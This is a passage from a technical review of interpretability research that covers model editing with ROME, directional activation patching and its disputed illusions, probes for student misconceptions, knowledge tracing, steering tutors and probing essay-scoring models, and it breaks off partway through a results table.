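A high rewrite score doesn't necessarily mean the edit replaced the model's knowledge. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used ROME to make GPT-2 XL name Rome as the capital of Canada. The edited model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for "tooth pain". In larger tests on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B, the edits took hold at least 96% of the time but carried over to reversed statements and synonyms much less often.

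This is partly because ROME ties the new answer to one subject's key, and "tooth pain" probably produces a different key from "toothache". Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store patterns of word use instead of knowledge. That goes further than the evidence, since an edit may fail because of how ROME works rather than how the model stored the original fact. They also report that many traces of individual facts lack the separate early and late sites that Meng and colleagues described.

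Edits do even worse when a question requires a further step. The RippleEdits test set checks whether a model accepts facts that follow from an edit. *SUIT* (2025) reports results for 100 edits about well-known subjects. On facts that follow logically, accuracy was 19% for MEMIT (a successor to ROME that spreads each edit over several layers) and 21% and 26% for two newer methods.

*CaKE* (2025) attributes part of the problem to editing particular layers. Suppose a ROME edit has moved the Space Needle to Paris, and someone asks which city has the tower built for the 1962 World's Fair. The model must first identify the tower as the Space Needle. If it does this in layers after the edited one, the edit has no effect and the model answers "Seattle". *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) found that writing the same edit into several layers raised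 accuracy on two-step questions by 15.5 percentage points. This was a 96% improvement, which implies that accuracy was still only about 32%.

Asking which country the Space Needle is in is difficult for a different reason: the model has to reason onward from the new fact. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) found that models answered only about 30% of such questions correctly after ordinary fine-tuning, and about as many after an edit with CaKE's method. When the new fact was the last step in the reasoning, fine-tuning succeeded 81% to 89% of the time. With the paper's own method, models did better on questions that required reasoning onward from the new fact than the unedited model did with its original facts, so this weakness is not inherent in editing. Still, a model can reliably repeat a new fact without being able to reason from it, which is another reason not to treat a successful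 edit as proof of where knowledge is stored.

### A direction that shouldn't work

The patches so far replaced whole hidden states or the outputs of whole blocks. To test for a particular property, researchers often patch only one direction, leaving the rest of the state alone. If **v** is a direction of length one, **h** the state in the current run and **h**′ the state in the other run, then

patched **h** = **h** + (**v**·**h**′ − **v**·**h**)**v**

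Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions by training. The researcher picks a variable, such as which of two names comes first in a sentence, and works out what the model should answer if that variable changed. Gradient descent then adjusts **v**, with the model frozen, to make patching along it produce the expected answers. Interchange accuracy is the share of patches on test data that produce the expected answer.

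*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a patch of this kind can succeed for the wrong reason. Its example is a tiny network that turns an input x into the hidden state (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second number plus the third, which always equals x. Suppose the network runs on the input 1 and the researcher patches in values from a run on 5, where the hidden state is (5, 0, 5).

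| Direction patched | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First number | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second number | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third number | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second together, (0.71, 0.71, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The third number carries the input to the output, so patching it works as expected. The first number varies with the input but has no effect on the output, which makes it *disconnected*. The second number could affect the output but is always zero, so it is *dormant*. In the last row, patching along a mixture of these two uses the difference in the first number to push the second away from zero. This changes the output to 5 through a route the network never uses by itself.

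An MLP block allows many such mixtures. In GPT-2 small, each block expands the vector to 3,072 numbers and then compresses it to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the longer vector are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the order of the names in the Ann and Tom task. They searched the MLP in layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little, and the residual stream just after that layer. The table shows how much of the logit difference between the right and wrong names each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average after the patch.

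| Place | Whole state patched | DAS direction | DAS direction without its disconnected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, layer 8 | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, patching one direction had a sizeable effect, although replacing the whole state had almost none. Removing the direction's disconnected part eliminated most of that effect. In the residual stream, where the disconnected part is the part that the name movers don't read, all three patches worked: the direction, the whole state, and the direction without its disconnected part. DAS could also find an effective direction after the researchers had replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, which makes it unlikely that it had discovered something the MLP had learned.

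The same mechanism may explain why ROME works at so many layers. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues could closely imitate ROME edits by changing the MLP's state along one direction, but this stopped working when they removed the disconnected part of that direction. So an edit can create a new route through an MLP that had no role in recalling the original fact.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They use the tiny network to argue that genuine directions would also fail the test. Even the third number's direction, (0, 0, 1), has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Patching with the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), changes the output from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the full effect.

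This calculation depends on leaving the remaining vector at its shorter length. If it is scaled up to length one, as the definition of a patch requires, the output is 5 again. Scaling up what remains of the illusory direction also gives 5, because only one direction in this network affects the output. The test therefore can't distinguish the genuine direction from the illusory one here, which partly supports Wu and colleagues. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in the tiny network, since rotating the hidden state would exchange the two directions' roles. They argue that in a real model, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP with other components that have different functions.

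Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a null result. A large relative drop in the logit difference can mean little if the model was nearly undecided to begin with. This is less of a concern here because the average preference in this task was strong, about 33 to 1 for the right name. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same behavior, so one that shifts the logit difference by half is important even if it rarely changes the answer by itself.

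The criticism is more convincing for the second experiment, on facts, than for the one on names. In the second experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. With so little data, DAS can find a direction that merely forces one answer. The experiment on names used new names and sentence templates for testing.

The two groups agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Wu and colleagues repeated the search for name order and also found it in the residual stream (about 70% interchange accuracy) but hardly at all in the MLP (about 4%). Both groups expect MLPs between two communicating components to contain directions like the one in dispute. They disagree about whether such a direction is part of how the model works or a by-product of the geometry. In practice, a researcher can search the residual stream first, train on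 many examples, test on new ones, and compare the result with that of patching the whole state.

### States the model never reaches

The illusory patch leaves the tiny network in the state (3, 2, 1), which no input could produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that this is a general problem. Suppose the natural states for some answer fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Copying the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle although both original states are on its edge. They found that DAS, sparse autoencoders, and patches that add the average difference between two classes also produce states that diverge from natural ones in practice.

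Divergence is harmless for many purposes if it doesn't change what later layers compute. For example, if later layers use only the sign of a number, an unusually large positive value has the same effect as an ordinary one. Divergence is harmful ("pernicious", in the paper's term) if it switches on a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs.

In one of the paper's examples, a network assigns a state to class A if any of three units is active, and to class B otherwise. The third unit adds the first two numbers of the state, subtracts the last two, and is active only if the result is positive. The natural states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The third unit is inactive for all four. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1,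 −0.5). The network then outputs "A", but only because the third unit has become active, which never happens for a natural class A state. Adding the same difference to (0, 0, 1, 1) also produces "A", but through a unit that is active for natural class A states, and the output alone doesn't show which kind of unit was responsible.

Grant and colleagues reduce divergence by adding a penalty to DAS that grows as the patched state moves away from the average of natural states with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty brought patched states closer to natural ones without lowering interchange accuracy. A smaller divergence makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't exclude them. Whether a hidden pathway matters also depends on the claim. A researcher who only wants to control the output may not care which pathway the patch uses.

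In a real model, nobody knows which patches work through hidden pathways. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore added their own hidden pathways to four models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. They designed each pathway to stay inactive on every test prompt and activate only when an intervention pushed the model beyond its normal range. They then switched the pathways off to see how much each patch had depended on them.

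When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted pathways, it readily used them. In one task, the model had to choose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". For the three types of pathway that drive individual neurons outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes got more than half of their effect from planted pathways, across all four models. With a fourth type, which combines normal values in an abnormal way, the share was 6% to 25%. On a second task, choosing singular or plural verbs, the share for the first three types was at most 7% in GPT-2 and 47% to 76% in Qwen. Liu and Chen suggest that DAS tends to use a shortcut when the shortcut is easier to use than the model's own mechanism. Because the pathways were planted, these figures don't measure how often such pathways exist in ordinary models.

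Measuring how far a patched state lies from natural ones did not identify the false successes. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures had AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46, worse than chance, so the false successes tended to lie closer to natural states than the genuine ones did. Liu and Chen had better results with a test of the later layers. They limited each neuron in those layers to its range in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. This gave AUROCs of 0.82 to 1.00 for the first three types of pathway, but only 0.39 to 0.70 for the fourth type in the three larger models.

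They also tried to prevent the problem in GPT-2 by penalising unnatural activity in later layers while training DAS. On the pronoun task, this cut the share of successes that relied mainly on planted pathways from nearly 100% to under 5%, and DAS still succeeded 87% to 89% of the time. The penalty did not help when they barred DAS from the directions that carried the genuine signal. DAS then succeeded less often, but at least 92% of its remaining successes still relied mainly on the planted pathways.

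The results for unmodified models are more reassuring. In all four, at most 0.8% of successes with standard methods depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range. The figure was zero for patches that copied a whole hidden state from a matched prompt. These patches are the closest to the version of causal tracing that Zhang and Nanda recommend, though Liu and Chen did not test noise. Qwen was the exception, with about 30% of its successes on the verb task looking suspicious when DAS could not use the most obvious directions. However, the check is poor at detecting one kind of false success. In the models with planted pathways, it caught 80% to 94% of the false successes that involved abnormal neurons, but at most 2.6% of those that involved abnormal combinations of normal values.

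## What do language models represent about students' mistakes and knowledge?

A tutor can help a student more if they know which mistake led to a wrong answer. In *Anticipating Errors Before Generation*, Kavuri, Elenjical and Varma (2026) used probes to test whether the hidden states of language models contain this information. They studied six open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They used multiple-choice mathematics questions from the educational platform Eedi, where many of the wrong options are labelled with the misconceptions behind them.

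### Twenty-three misconceptions

One of the questions is "Solve 2n + 3 ≤ 3n − 7".

| Option | Misconception |
|---|---|
| A. 2 ≤ n | Uses the same operation instead of the inverse |
| B. 10 ≤ n | None (correct answer) |
| C. n ≤ 10 | Multiplies or divides by a negative number without reversing the inequality |
| D. −4 ≤ n | Uses the same operation instead of the inverse |

A student who tries to get rid of the −7 by subtracting 7 instead of adding it gets 3 − 7 = −4, which leads to option D.

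The full set has 4,370 labeled wrong options covering 1,604 misconceptions, most of which occur only once or twice. Kavuri and colleagues kept the 23 misconceptions with at least 15 examples, which left 565 wrong answers. The misconception behind options A and D is the most common of the 23, and the one behind option C was too rare to include.

Each prompt named the topic and gave the question and one option. Kavuri and colleagues saved the hidden state at the option's last token in every layer and trained linear probes to choose among the 23 misconceptions. They split the data into five parts and tested on each part after training on the other four. All questions on a topic stayed in the same part, so the probes were always tested on topics missing from their training data. In a second version, the prompt left out the option and the probes used the hidden state at the end of the question.

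The table gives the percentage of correct predictions at each probe's best layer. The last column is for a separate probe that predicts whether an option is right or wrong.

| Model | Misconception, from question and option | Misconception, from question only | Right or wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the most common label | 9.6 | 9.6 | 75.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 43.5 | 40.3 | 74.7 |
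| Llama-3.2-3B | 42.7 | 44.3 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.4 | 42.1 | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0 | 39.7 | 78.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.6 | 40.5 | 74.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 46.5 | 44.6 | 78.9 |

The misconception probes did far better than random guessing, and not only on the common categories. Their macro-F1 score, which gives all 23 categories equal weight, was 0.33 to 0.39, compared with 0.04 for guessing. Larger models were not consistently better, but Kavuri and colleagues ran the three largest with compressed weights, so the effect of size is unclear.

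Nonlinear probes scored lower than linear ones in 11 of 12 comparisons, which suggests that a linear probe can recover most of the available information. But each probe was trained on only about 450 examples, so the nonlinear ones may have overfit. The result may also not extend to models that reason at length before answering. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used probes to predict, before a model began to write, whether it would solve a problem. For gpt-oss-20b at high reasoning effort, a nonlinear probe had an AUROC of 0.76 on one measure of success, compared with 0.64 for a linear probe.

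### Do the models anticipate errors?

The question-only result is the most interesting one, because the probe predicts the mistake before the model has seen any wrong answer. Kavuri and colleagues say this is consistent with models encoding likely errors as they read the question, but they state clearly that they have not shown that the models use this information. A simpler possible explanation for the probe's accuracy is that the hidden state contains only what kind of question this is, and the probe has learned which misconception usually goes with that kind.

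The prompt makes this easy by naming the topic. Some of the 23 labels nearly name a topic too, such as "Does not recognise difference of two squares" or "Does not understand bar modelling in algebra", although the topic line never mentions a misconception. Testing on new topics helps less than it seems to, because Eedi's topics are narrow. The 391 questions in the experiment cover 188 topics within 69 broader subjects. The example question's topic is linear inequalities with the unknown on both sides, so a probe tested on it could have trained on inequalities with the unknown on one side.

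Most questions also have only one possible label, since in 338 of the 391, all the wrong options in the experiment share a single misconception. A probe that detected only the type of question would therefore do about as well with or without the option.

Kavuri and colleagues' one control for the question-only condition was a probe trained to predict the letter of the correct answer from the question alone. It was right 26% to 29% of the time, close to the 25% expected by chance. They conclude that the state does not simply encode the answer key. But the question alone doesn't indicate that 10 ≤ n will appear as option B, so this probe could be at chance even if the model had already worked out that answer. The control therefore doesn't show whether the model has solved the problem, or whether the original probe depends on the topic.

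The experiment also could not test whether a model can tell common errors from rare ones, as it should if it anticipates students' errors. The labels describe the wrong options on offer, and the public data don't include how many students chose each one.

### The same pattern without any mistakes

Kavuri and colleagues repeated the experiment on a second dataset, *ConceptKT* (Kang, Tang and Yen, 2026), which has annotations for 4,048 worked solutions by six students. Three experts marked which of 55 concepts each problem requires and, for 463 of the wrong solutions, which concepts the student was missing. One problem asks how many 4 × 2 metre metal sheets a welder needs for a cube-shaped tank that holds a million litres. A student divided the tank's volume by the area of a sheet, and the experts marked volume and area calculation as missing. The experts agreed fairly well on the missing concepts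 (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Kavuri and colleagues labelled each problem with the first concept on its list of required concepts and gave all four wrong options the same label. Labels for missing concepts would have been the natural choice, but there are few of them, and the data do not record which multiple-choice option each student chose. Linear probes identified a problem's first listed concept from among the 25 most common with 82% to 84% accuracy, compared with 16% for always guessing the most common one. Macro-F1 rose from 0.73–0.76 to 0.77–0.80 when the option was left out.

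These labels don't describe mistakes, since a problem about simple interest requires the same concept whether or not a student gets it wrong. Yet the results resemble those for misconceptions, in that the probes are accurate, don't need the wrong option, and work from early layers. In three of the six models, the question-only probe came most of the way to its best score after a single layer, which suggests that it depends largely on the problem's wording. The replication shows that the method can detect types of question, but it gives no additional reason to think that the models anticipate errors and, if anything, makes the simpler explanation more plausible.

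### Why the order of the layers is weak evidence

Kavuri and colleagues also compared where in the network each kind of information appears. They defined the emergence layer as the first layer at which a probe reaches 80% of its peak macro-F1 above chance. Misconceptions emerged 28% to 53% of the way through the layers, while the correctness of an option emerged 57% to 96% of the way through. This order held in all six models with thresholds of 60% and 70%, but reversed in two of them with a threshold of 90%.

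The correctness probe is the weak point in this comparison. In three of the six models, it did slightly worse than always answering "wrong". Its macro-F1 exceeded chance, but often only slightly. In Gemma-2-2B, it peaked at 0.575, against a chance level of 0.5, so the emergence layer is the first to reach 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.075 = 0.56. Scores on the correctness tasks had standard deviations of up to 0.035 across the five parts of the data, so noise could easily change which layer that is. Gemma-2-9B had the best correctness probe, with a macro-F1 of 0.706, and is one of the two models in which the order reversed at 90%.

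Correctness plausibly does appear late. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), the accuracy of probes trained to predict the right answer rose sharply after the middle layers. A model has to do some mathematics to tell whether 10 ≤ n is right, but it can recognise an inequality from the symbols. Any property that depends mostly on wording would probably emerge before correctness, so the order doesn't show that a model considers a student's error before working out the answer.

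### Tests that could decide it

The most useful control would be a text-only classifier, trained and tested on the same five parts of the data. If it also reached 45%, we would learn almost nothing from the probes about how the models represent mistakes. A network with random weights would be another good baseline, since Kavuri and colleagues compared their probes only with guessing. They could also remove the topic line and keep whole subjects together when dividing the data.

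A stricter test would compare misconceptions within a topic. Four of the 23 misconceptions concern rounding: rounding down instead of up, up instead of down, too much, and too little. A student who rounds down instead of up would round 3.47 to one decimal place incorrectly but 3.42 correctly. A probe that detected only the topic could not tell these two questions apart.

None of these controls could show that a model uses the information. That would require an intervention, which Kavuri and colleagues did not run. An intervention should test a behaviour that should depend on the misconception, such as predicting which wrong option a student will choose. In the example question, a researcher could change the hidden state along the probe's directions from "same operation" to "inequality not reversed". If the model uses this information, its prediction should change from −4 ≤ n to n ≤ 10, while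 its own solution to the problem should stay the same. The researcher could compare these results with those from edits of equal size in random directions and edits that change only the topic.

In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) carried out part of such a programme for a related property, the difficulty of a problem. They probed 60 models and then used a probe's direction to steer one of them. The highest rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty was 0.88 on competition problems, where difficulty was measured from human results, but only 0.58 on school problems, where it was measured from language models' success rates. They infer that models encode difficulty for humans better than difficulty for models, although the two sets also contain very different problems.

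They then added the difficulty direction to the hidden states of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, while it solved problems. Steering towards "easy" raised accuracy on easy, medium and hard problems. In the example they give, the unsteered model repeats a single word until it reaches the length limit, while the steered model writes some code and finds the right answer. Steering also made most other answers shorter. The direction clearly affects the output, but accuracy may have improved because steering prevents this kind of breakdown, which could happen even if the model doesn't normally use the direction to judge difficulty.

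### How deep knowledge tracing follows a student

Misconception labels describe one answer at a time. Knowledge tracing, which is unrelated to causal tracing, uses a student's past answers to predict how they will do on the next exercise. The classic method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, keeps a separate estimate for each skill of whether the student has mastered it. Piech, Spencer and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Knowledge Tracing*, replaced these estimates with the hidden state of a recurrent network, which reads the answers one by one. The simpler of their two versions updates the state as follows:

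**h**ₜ = tanh(W **x**ₜ + V **h**ₜ₋₁ + **b**)

**y**ₜ = σ(U **h**ₜ + **c**)

Here **x**ₜ encodes which exercise the student answered and whether the answer was right, **h**ₜ₋₁ is the state before that answer, and **y**ₜ gives the probability that the student will answer each exercise correctly. The tanh function keeps each number in the state between −1 and 1, and σ turns scores into probabilities. Training adjusts W, V, U, **b** and **c** to make the predictions as accurate as possible.

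Suppose there are only two kinds of exercise, fractions and equations, and the state consists of two numbers. A right answer on fractions adds (1, 0.2) inside the tanh, a right answer on equations adds (0.2, 1), and wrong answers subtract the same amounts. V halves the old state, U doubles the new one, and **b** and **c** are zero. A student answers two fraction exercises correctly and then gets an equation wrong.

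| Latest answer | Hidden state | Next fraction right | Next equation right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 50% | 50% |
| Fraction, right | (0.76, 0.20) | 82% | 60% |
| Fraction, right | (0.88, 0.29) | 85% | 64% |
| Equation, wrong | (0.24, −0.69) | 62% | 20% |

Getting the equation wrong also lowers the prediction for fractions by 23 points, mostly because the network halves the old state at every step. In this example, the first number in the state tracks fractions and the second tracks equations. But Piech and colleagues' networks had states of 200 numbers, and training did not assign a skill to any of them.

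On data from 47,495 Khan Academy students, a more complex recurrent network called an LSTM predicted answers with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.68 for Bayesian knowledge tracing. Piech and colleagues also tested whether the network had learned which exercises were related. They measured how strongly a right answer on one exercise affected the prediction for another. In simulated data with five hidden concepts, grouping the exercises by this measure recovered the concepts perfectly, although the network never received the concept labels.

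### Does the state record skills or general ability?

A network can predict well without keeping track of each skill, because students who do well on one topic tend to do well on others. Ding and Larson (2021), in *On the Interpretability of Deep Learning Based Models for Knowledge Tracing*, tested this with a simulated student who answers 100 exercises on a single skill, all correctly. When they repeated the simulation with other skills, the network's internal activations started in different places for each skill but ended at nearly the same point. After 20 correct answers, the network predicted success on most of the other skills too.

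The state of the small network above, by contrast, depends on which skill the student practised. It settles near (0.90, 0.36) if the student keeps answering fractions correctly, and near (0.36, 0.90) if they keep answering equations correctly. The trained network seems to lose this information. Ding and Larson conclude that deep knowledge tracing probably learns a student's general ability instead of their mastery of each skill. This is reasonable, but hardly any real student answers 100 exercises on one skill without a mistake, so the states of ordinary students might still contain information about separate skills. Probes for each skill could test this.

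Such probes would need a strong baseline. When Ding and Larson left the recurrent part of the network at its random starting weights and trained only the output layer, the AUROC fell by only 0.02 to 0.03 on each of six datasets. On one version of a standard dataset, it fell from 0.81 to 0.79. Most of the network's accuracy is therefore not evidence that it learned to represent knowledge in its hidden states. Similarly, a probe of ELMo did nearly as well on an untrained network as on the trained one.

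Ding and Larson also rearranged the exercises so that different skills alternated more, while keeping the order within each skill. Bayesian knowledge tracing would make the same predictions either way, because it treats each skill separately, but the AUROC of deep knowledge tracing fell from 0.81 to 0.72 on the same dataset. The network depends heavily on recent answers, whatever skill they belong to. It also sometimes lowered its predictions for other skills after a right answer, which is hard to justify if those predictions are meant to estimate knowledge. *Addressing Two Problems in Deep Knowledge Tracing via Prediction-Consistent Regularization* (2018) had already tried to reduce similar inconsistencies by adding penalties to the training loss.

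The output layer offers another way to interpret the hidden state. It applies logistic regression to the state for each exercise, so it is in effect a set of linear probes trained together with the network. Item response theory, the standard statistical theory of testing, uses the same formula, with the student's abilities in place of the hidden state and the exercise's easiness as the constant. *Deep Knowledge Tracing is an implicit dynamic multidimensional item response theory model* (Vie and Kashima, 2023) develops this comparison and shows that a simpler output stage can predict better. Because the output layer produces the predictions, the network necessarily uses the information these probes extract, but none of the directions in the state has to correspond to a skill a teacher would recognise.

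*RegKT* (2026) trains its network to associate each hidden state with a single number for the student's proficiency. Teachers could plot this number over time to see whether the model's estimate of a student is rising. Because training imposes this link, reading proficiency from the state doesn't show what such networks learn by themselves. *Towards Interpretable Deep Learning Models for Knowledge Tracing* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) instead works backwards from predictions, using layer-wise relevance propagation to divide the credit for a prediction among the student's earlier answers. This method doesn't change the hidden state, so it can't replace an intervention.

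### Language models as knowledge tracers

Newer systems give a student's history to a language model and ask for a prediction in words or numbers. The evidence about these systems comes mainly from their outputs. *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025) gave three language models 50 answers from a simulated student and asked for a summary of what the student knew. All three correctly described which skills the student had mastered, but only OpenAI's o1 identified any of the student's four misconceptions, and it found just one. *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (2025) argues that language models can't produce stable estimates of mastery across all skills, even after fine-tuning.

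These failures don't show what the hidden states contain, since a model can encode information that doesn't appear in its answers. No published study seems to have edited a language model's hidden states during knowledge tracing and checked whether its predictions change as expected. Ding and Larson came closest with their simulated students for recurrent networks, but they changed the students' answers and didn't edit the hidden state directly. A direct test would take the model's hidden state for a student who has mastered fractions, copy its component along a "fractions" direction into a run for a student who hasn't, and check that only predictions about fractions improve.

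### Simulated students that give up their mistakes

Developers also use language models to simulate students for tutoring systems and trainee teachers to practise on. A useful simulated student should keep making the same mistake until someone explains it. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) tested seven models with 4 to 120 billion parameters on Eedi and a set of arithmetic problems. Each model received a wrong answer to defend, then targeted, misaligned or generic feedback. For example, a student who thinks that 182 − 125 is 63 may be subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column. Targeted feedback would address borrowing, misaligned feedback would address a different misconception, and generic feedback would indicate only that the answer is wrong.

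Their selective flip score measures how much more often the model switches to the right answer after targeted feedback:

score = F(targeted) − ½ [F(misaligned) + F(generic)]

where F is the proportion of switches. On Eedi, gpt-oss-120b switched 97%, 95% and 97% of the time, a score of 0.01. Llama-3.1-8B scored higher, at 0.11, with 66%, 59% and 51%, partly because it could less often solve the problem unaided. The stronger models apparently solved the problem again as soon as they learned that the answer was wrong. Asking them to explain the mistaken reasoning beforehand didn't help. Some gave a coherent explanation that matched the misconception and then abandoned it after any feedback.

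This result calls for caution in interpreting the misconception probes, because a misconception may have little effect on what a model does next, even if the model's hidden states contain it and the model can put it into words. The test is somewhat harsh, because the prompt gave the wrong answer without naming the misconception, and some real students also correct themselves when a teacher says only that an answer is wrong. Fine-tuning on examples of selective behaviour raised the score by 0.56 for Qwen3-4B on the arithmetic problems, but by only 0.09 for Llama-3.1-8B on Eedi. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that prompted models imitated real students poorly and that fine-tuned models did better but remained limited.

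Do and colleagues measured only behaviour and left probing to future work. A probe could show whether the misconception is still decodable after feedback, and steering the model towards the misconception could test whether a stronger representation makes the simulated student keep making the mistake.

### Steering a tutor

For tutors, researchers have tried steering directly. Lee, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs*, wanted Llama-3.1-8B to imitate the styles of 21 human tutors from an online mathematics platform. They first fine-tuned the model on all the tutors' dialogues to get an average tutor. They then trained a vector **v** and a strength δ for each tutor to make that tutor's real replies more likely than the average model's. During a conversation, they changed the final layer's hidden state at every token:

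new **h** = **h** + αδ**v**

where α sets the overall strength. In the middle of dialogues, where most of the teaching happens, steering raised the average similarity to the real tutor's replies from 0.385 to 0.426. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred the steered reply 58.7% of the time. In the opening turns, which are mostly greetings, similarity fell from 0.392 to 0.321. Stronger steering won more comparisons but reduced the overlap with the tutors' actual words.

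The vector does change the model's style, but it may capture little about individual tutors. All 21 tutors share the same direction and have positive strengths, so the method can only push their replies the same way by different amounts. The trained strengths also typically differed by only about 10%. Much of the improvement could come from a general shift towards human replies. Lee and colleagues could check this by swapping the strengths between tutors. Because they steered the last layer, the model had no further layers in which to work out a different teaching strategy, and the vector could only change which words the model preferred at each token.

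For a student, whether a tutor adapts to what they know matters more than whether it can estimate what they know. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of tutoring systems, treats making this estimate and acting on it as separate steps. An experiment could test the second step with two conversations that differ only in the student's misconception, by copying the tutor model's hidden state at the student's answer from the first conversation into the second. If the model uses the misconception to choose its next hint, the hint in the second conversation should address the mistake from the first.

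## Do essay-scoring models apply the rubric they are given?

An essay-scoring model can fail in the same way as a tutor. It can contain information about a student's writing but give a grade that doesn't depend on it. Automated essay scoring began in the 1960s. Early systems measured hand-designed features, such as sentence length, and combined them into a score. Later systems used models such as BERT, fine-tuned on essays scored by human raters. Many recent systems give a large language model the essay and a rubric and ask for a score.

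A holistic score is a single number for the whole essay. An analytic rubric divides writing into criteria, such as grammar, vocabulary and organisation, and describes each level of each criterion. A model applies such a rubric if its score depends on every criterion in the way the rubric describes. Most studies report something weaker, the agreement between the model's scores and those of human raters. The standard measure is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK):

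QWK = 1 − D / D₀

QWK is 1 − D/D₀, where D is the average squared difference between the two sets of scores and D₀ is the same average after randomly shuffling one set. If D is 0.4 and D₀ is 1, QWK is 0.6. QWK is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the better essays in a dataset are also longer, a model could reach a respectable QWK just by rewarding length.

### Reading scores from activations

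Probes can also score essays directly. In *Activations as Features*, Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave six language models each essay, the question it answered, and an instruction to evaluate the essay's overall quality or one trait, such as organisation. They then trained a linear probe on each attention head's output at the last token to predict the human score. The essays answered eight questions, and the probes were always tested on a question missing from their training data.

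The best heads in Qwen3-8B reached an average QWK of 0.654, compared with 0.597 for the best of six earlier systems built for this task. But Chi and colleagues chose the best head by its test score, and a model such as Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads to choose from, so they say the comparison doesn't show that their method is better. A QWK of 0.65 is still very unlikely to arise by chance alone, so essay quality is decodable. A probe given only the essay's length would have been a useful baseline.

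The instruction made a large difference. Removing it lowered Llama-2-7B's average QWK from 0.652 to 0.541, and using only the essay lowered it to 0.527. Part of the drop may come from reading a different token, since the last token without the instruction is the end of the essay.

Chi and colleagues also computed a direction for each trait from high- and low-scoring essays. For five of the eight questions, the directions for different traits had an average cosine similarity above 0.8 in all three models. This could mean that the models represent overall essay quality, but the similarity could also come from the human raters, whose scores for different traits tend to be correlated.

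Fiacco, Adamson and Rosé (2023), in *Towards Extracting and Understanding the Implicit Rubrics*, had earlier looked inside four Longformers (transformers for long texts), each fine-tuned to score essays on one trait: organisation, main idea, support or language. All four models' scores agreed well with those of human raters, with QWKs of 0.78 to 0.84. Fiacco and colleagues extracted groups of neurons that were active together and looked for correlations between these groups and measurable features of the essays.

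Some of the matches made sense. Rhetorical relations, such as a contrast between two clauses, made up 41% of the matched features for the organisation model but only 23% for the main idea model. Word lists made up 26% for the model that scored language, more than for any of the other three. But all four models also had groups that tracked simple statistics, especially the number of paragraphs. Other groups matched the demographics of students' schools. Fiacco and colleagues think many of these reflect the essay's topic, because some questions were set only at certain schools.

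The study counted a correlation of at least 0.2 as a match. In the smallest comparison, which had 72 essays, about 9% of unrelated pairs would reach that threshold by chance. The study also didn't remove any feature from the activations, as amnesic probing would, so it can't show which features the scores depend on.

### Decoding a score from 25 models

Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, added an intervention. They tested 25 open base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training to follow instructions, ranging from 0.13 to 10.31 billion parameters. The essays were 75 responses to BESTEP, a Taiwanese test of academic English for college students. Human raters gave each response an overall score, from 1 to 5 for the first part of the test and from 1 to 6 for the other two parts.

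Huang and colleagues first trained linear probes to predict the human score from the hidden state at the end of the grading prompt, where the model would write its own score. They trained each probe on all but one of the responses to one part of the test, then used it to predict the score of the response left out. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average score, and negative for anything worse. The table gives the R² at each model's best layer, averaged across models.

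| Part | Responses | Average length | Best-layer R² | Models better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Short answers | 21 | 47 words | 0.43 | 9 of 25 |
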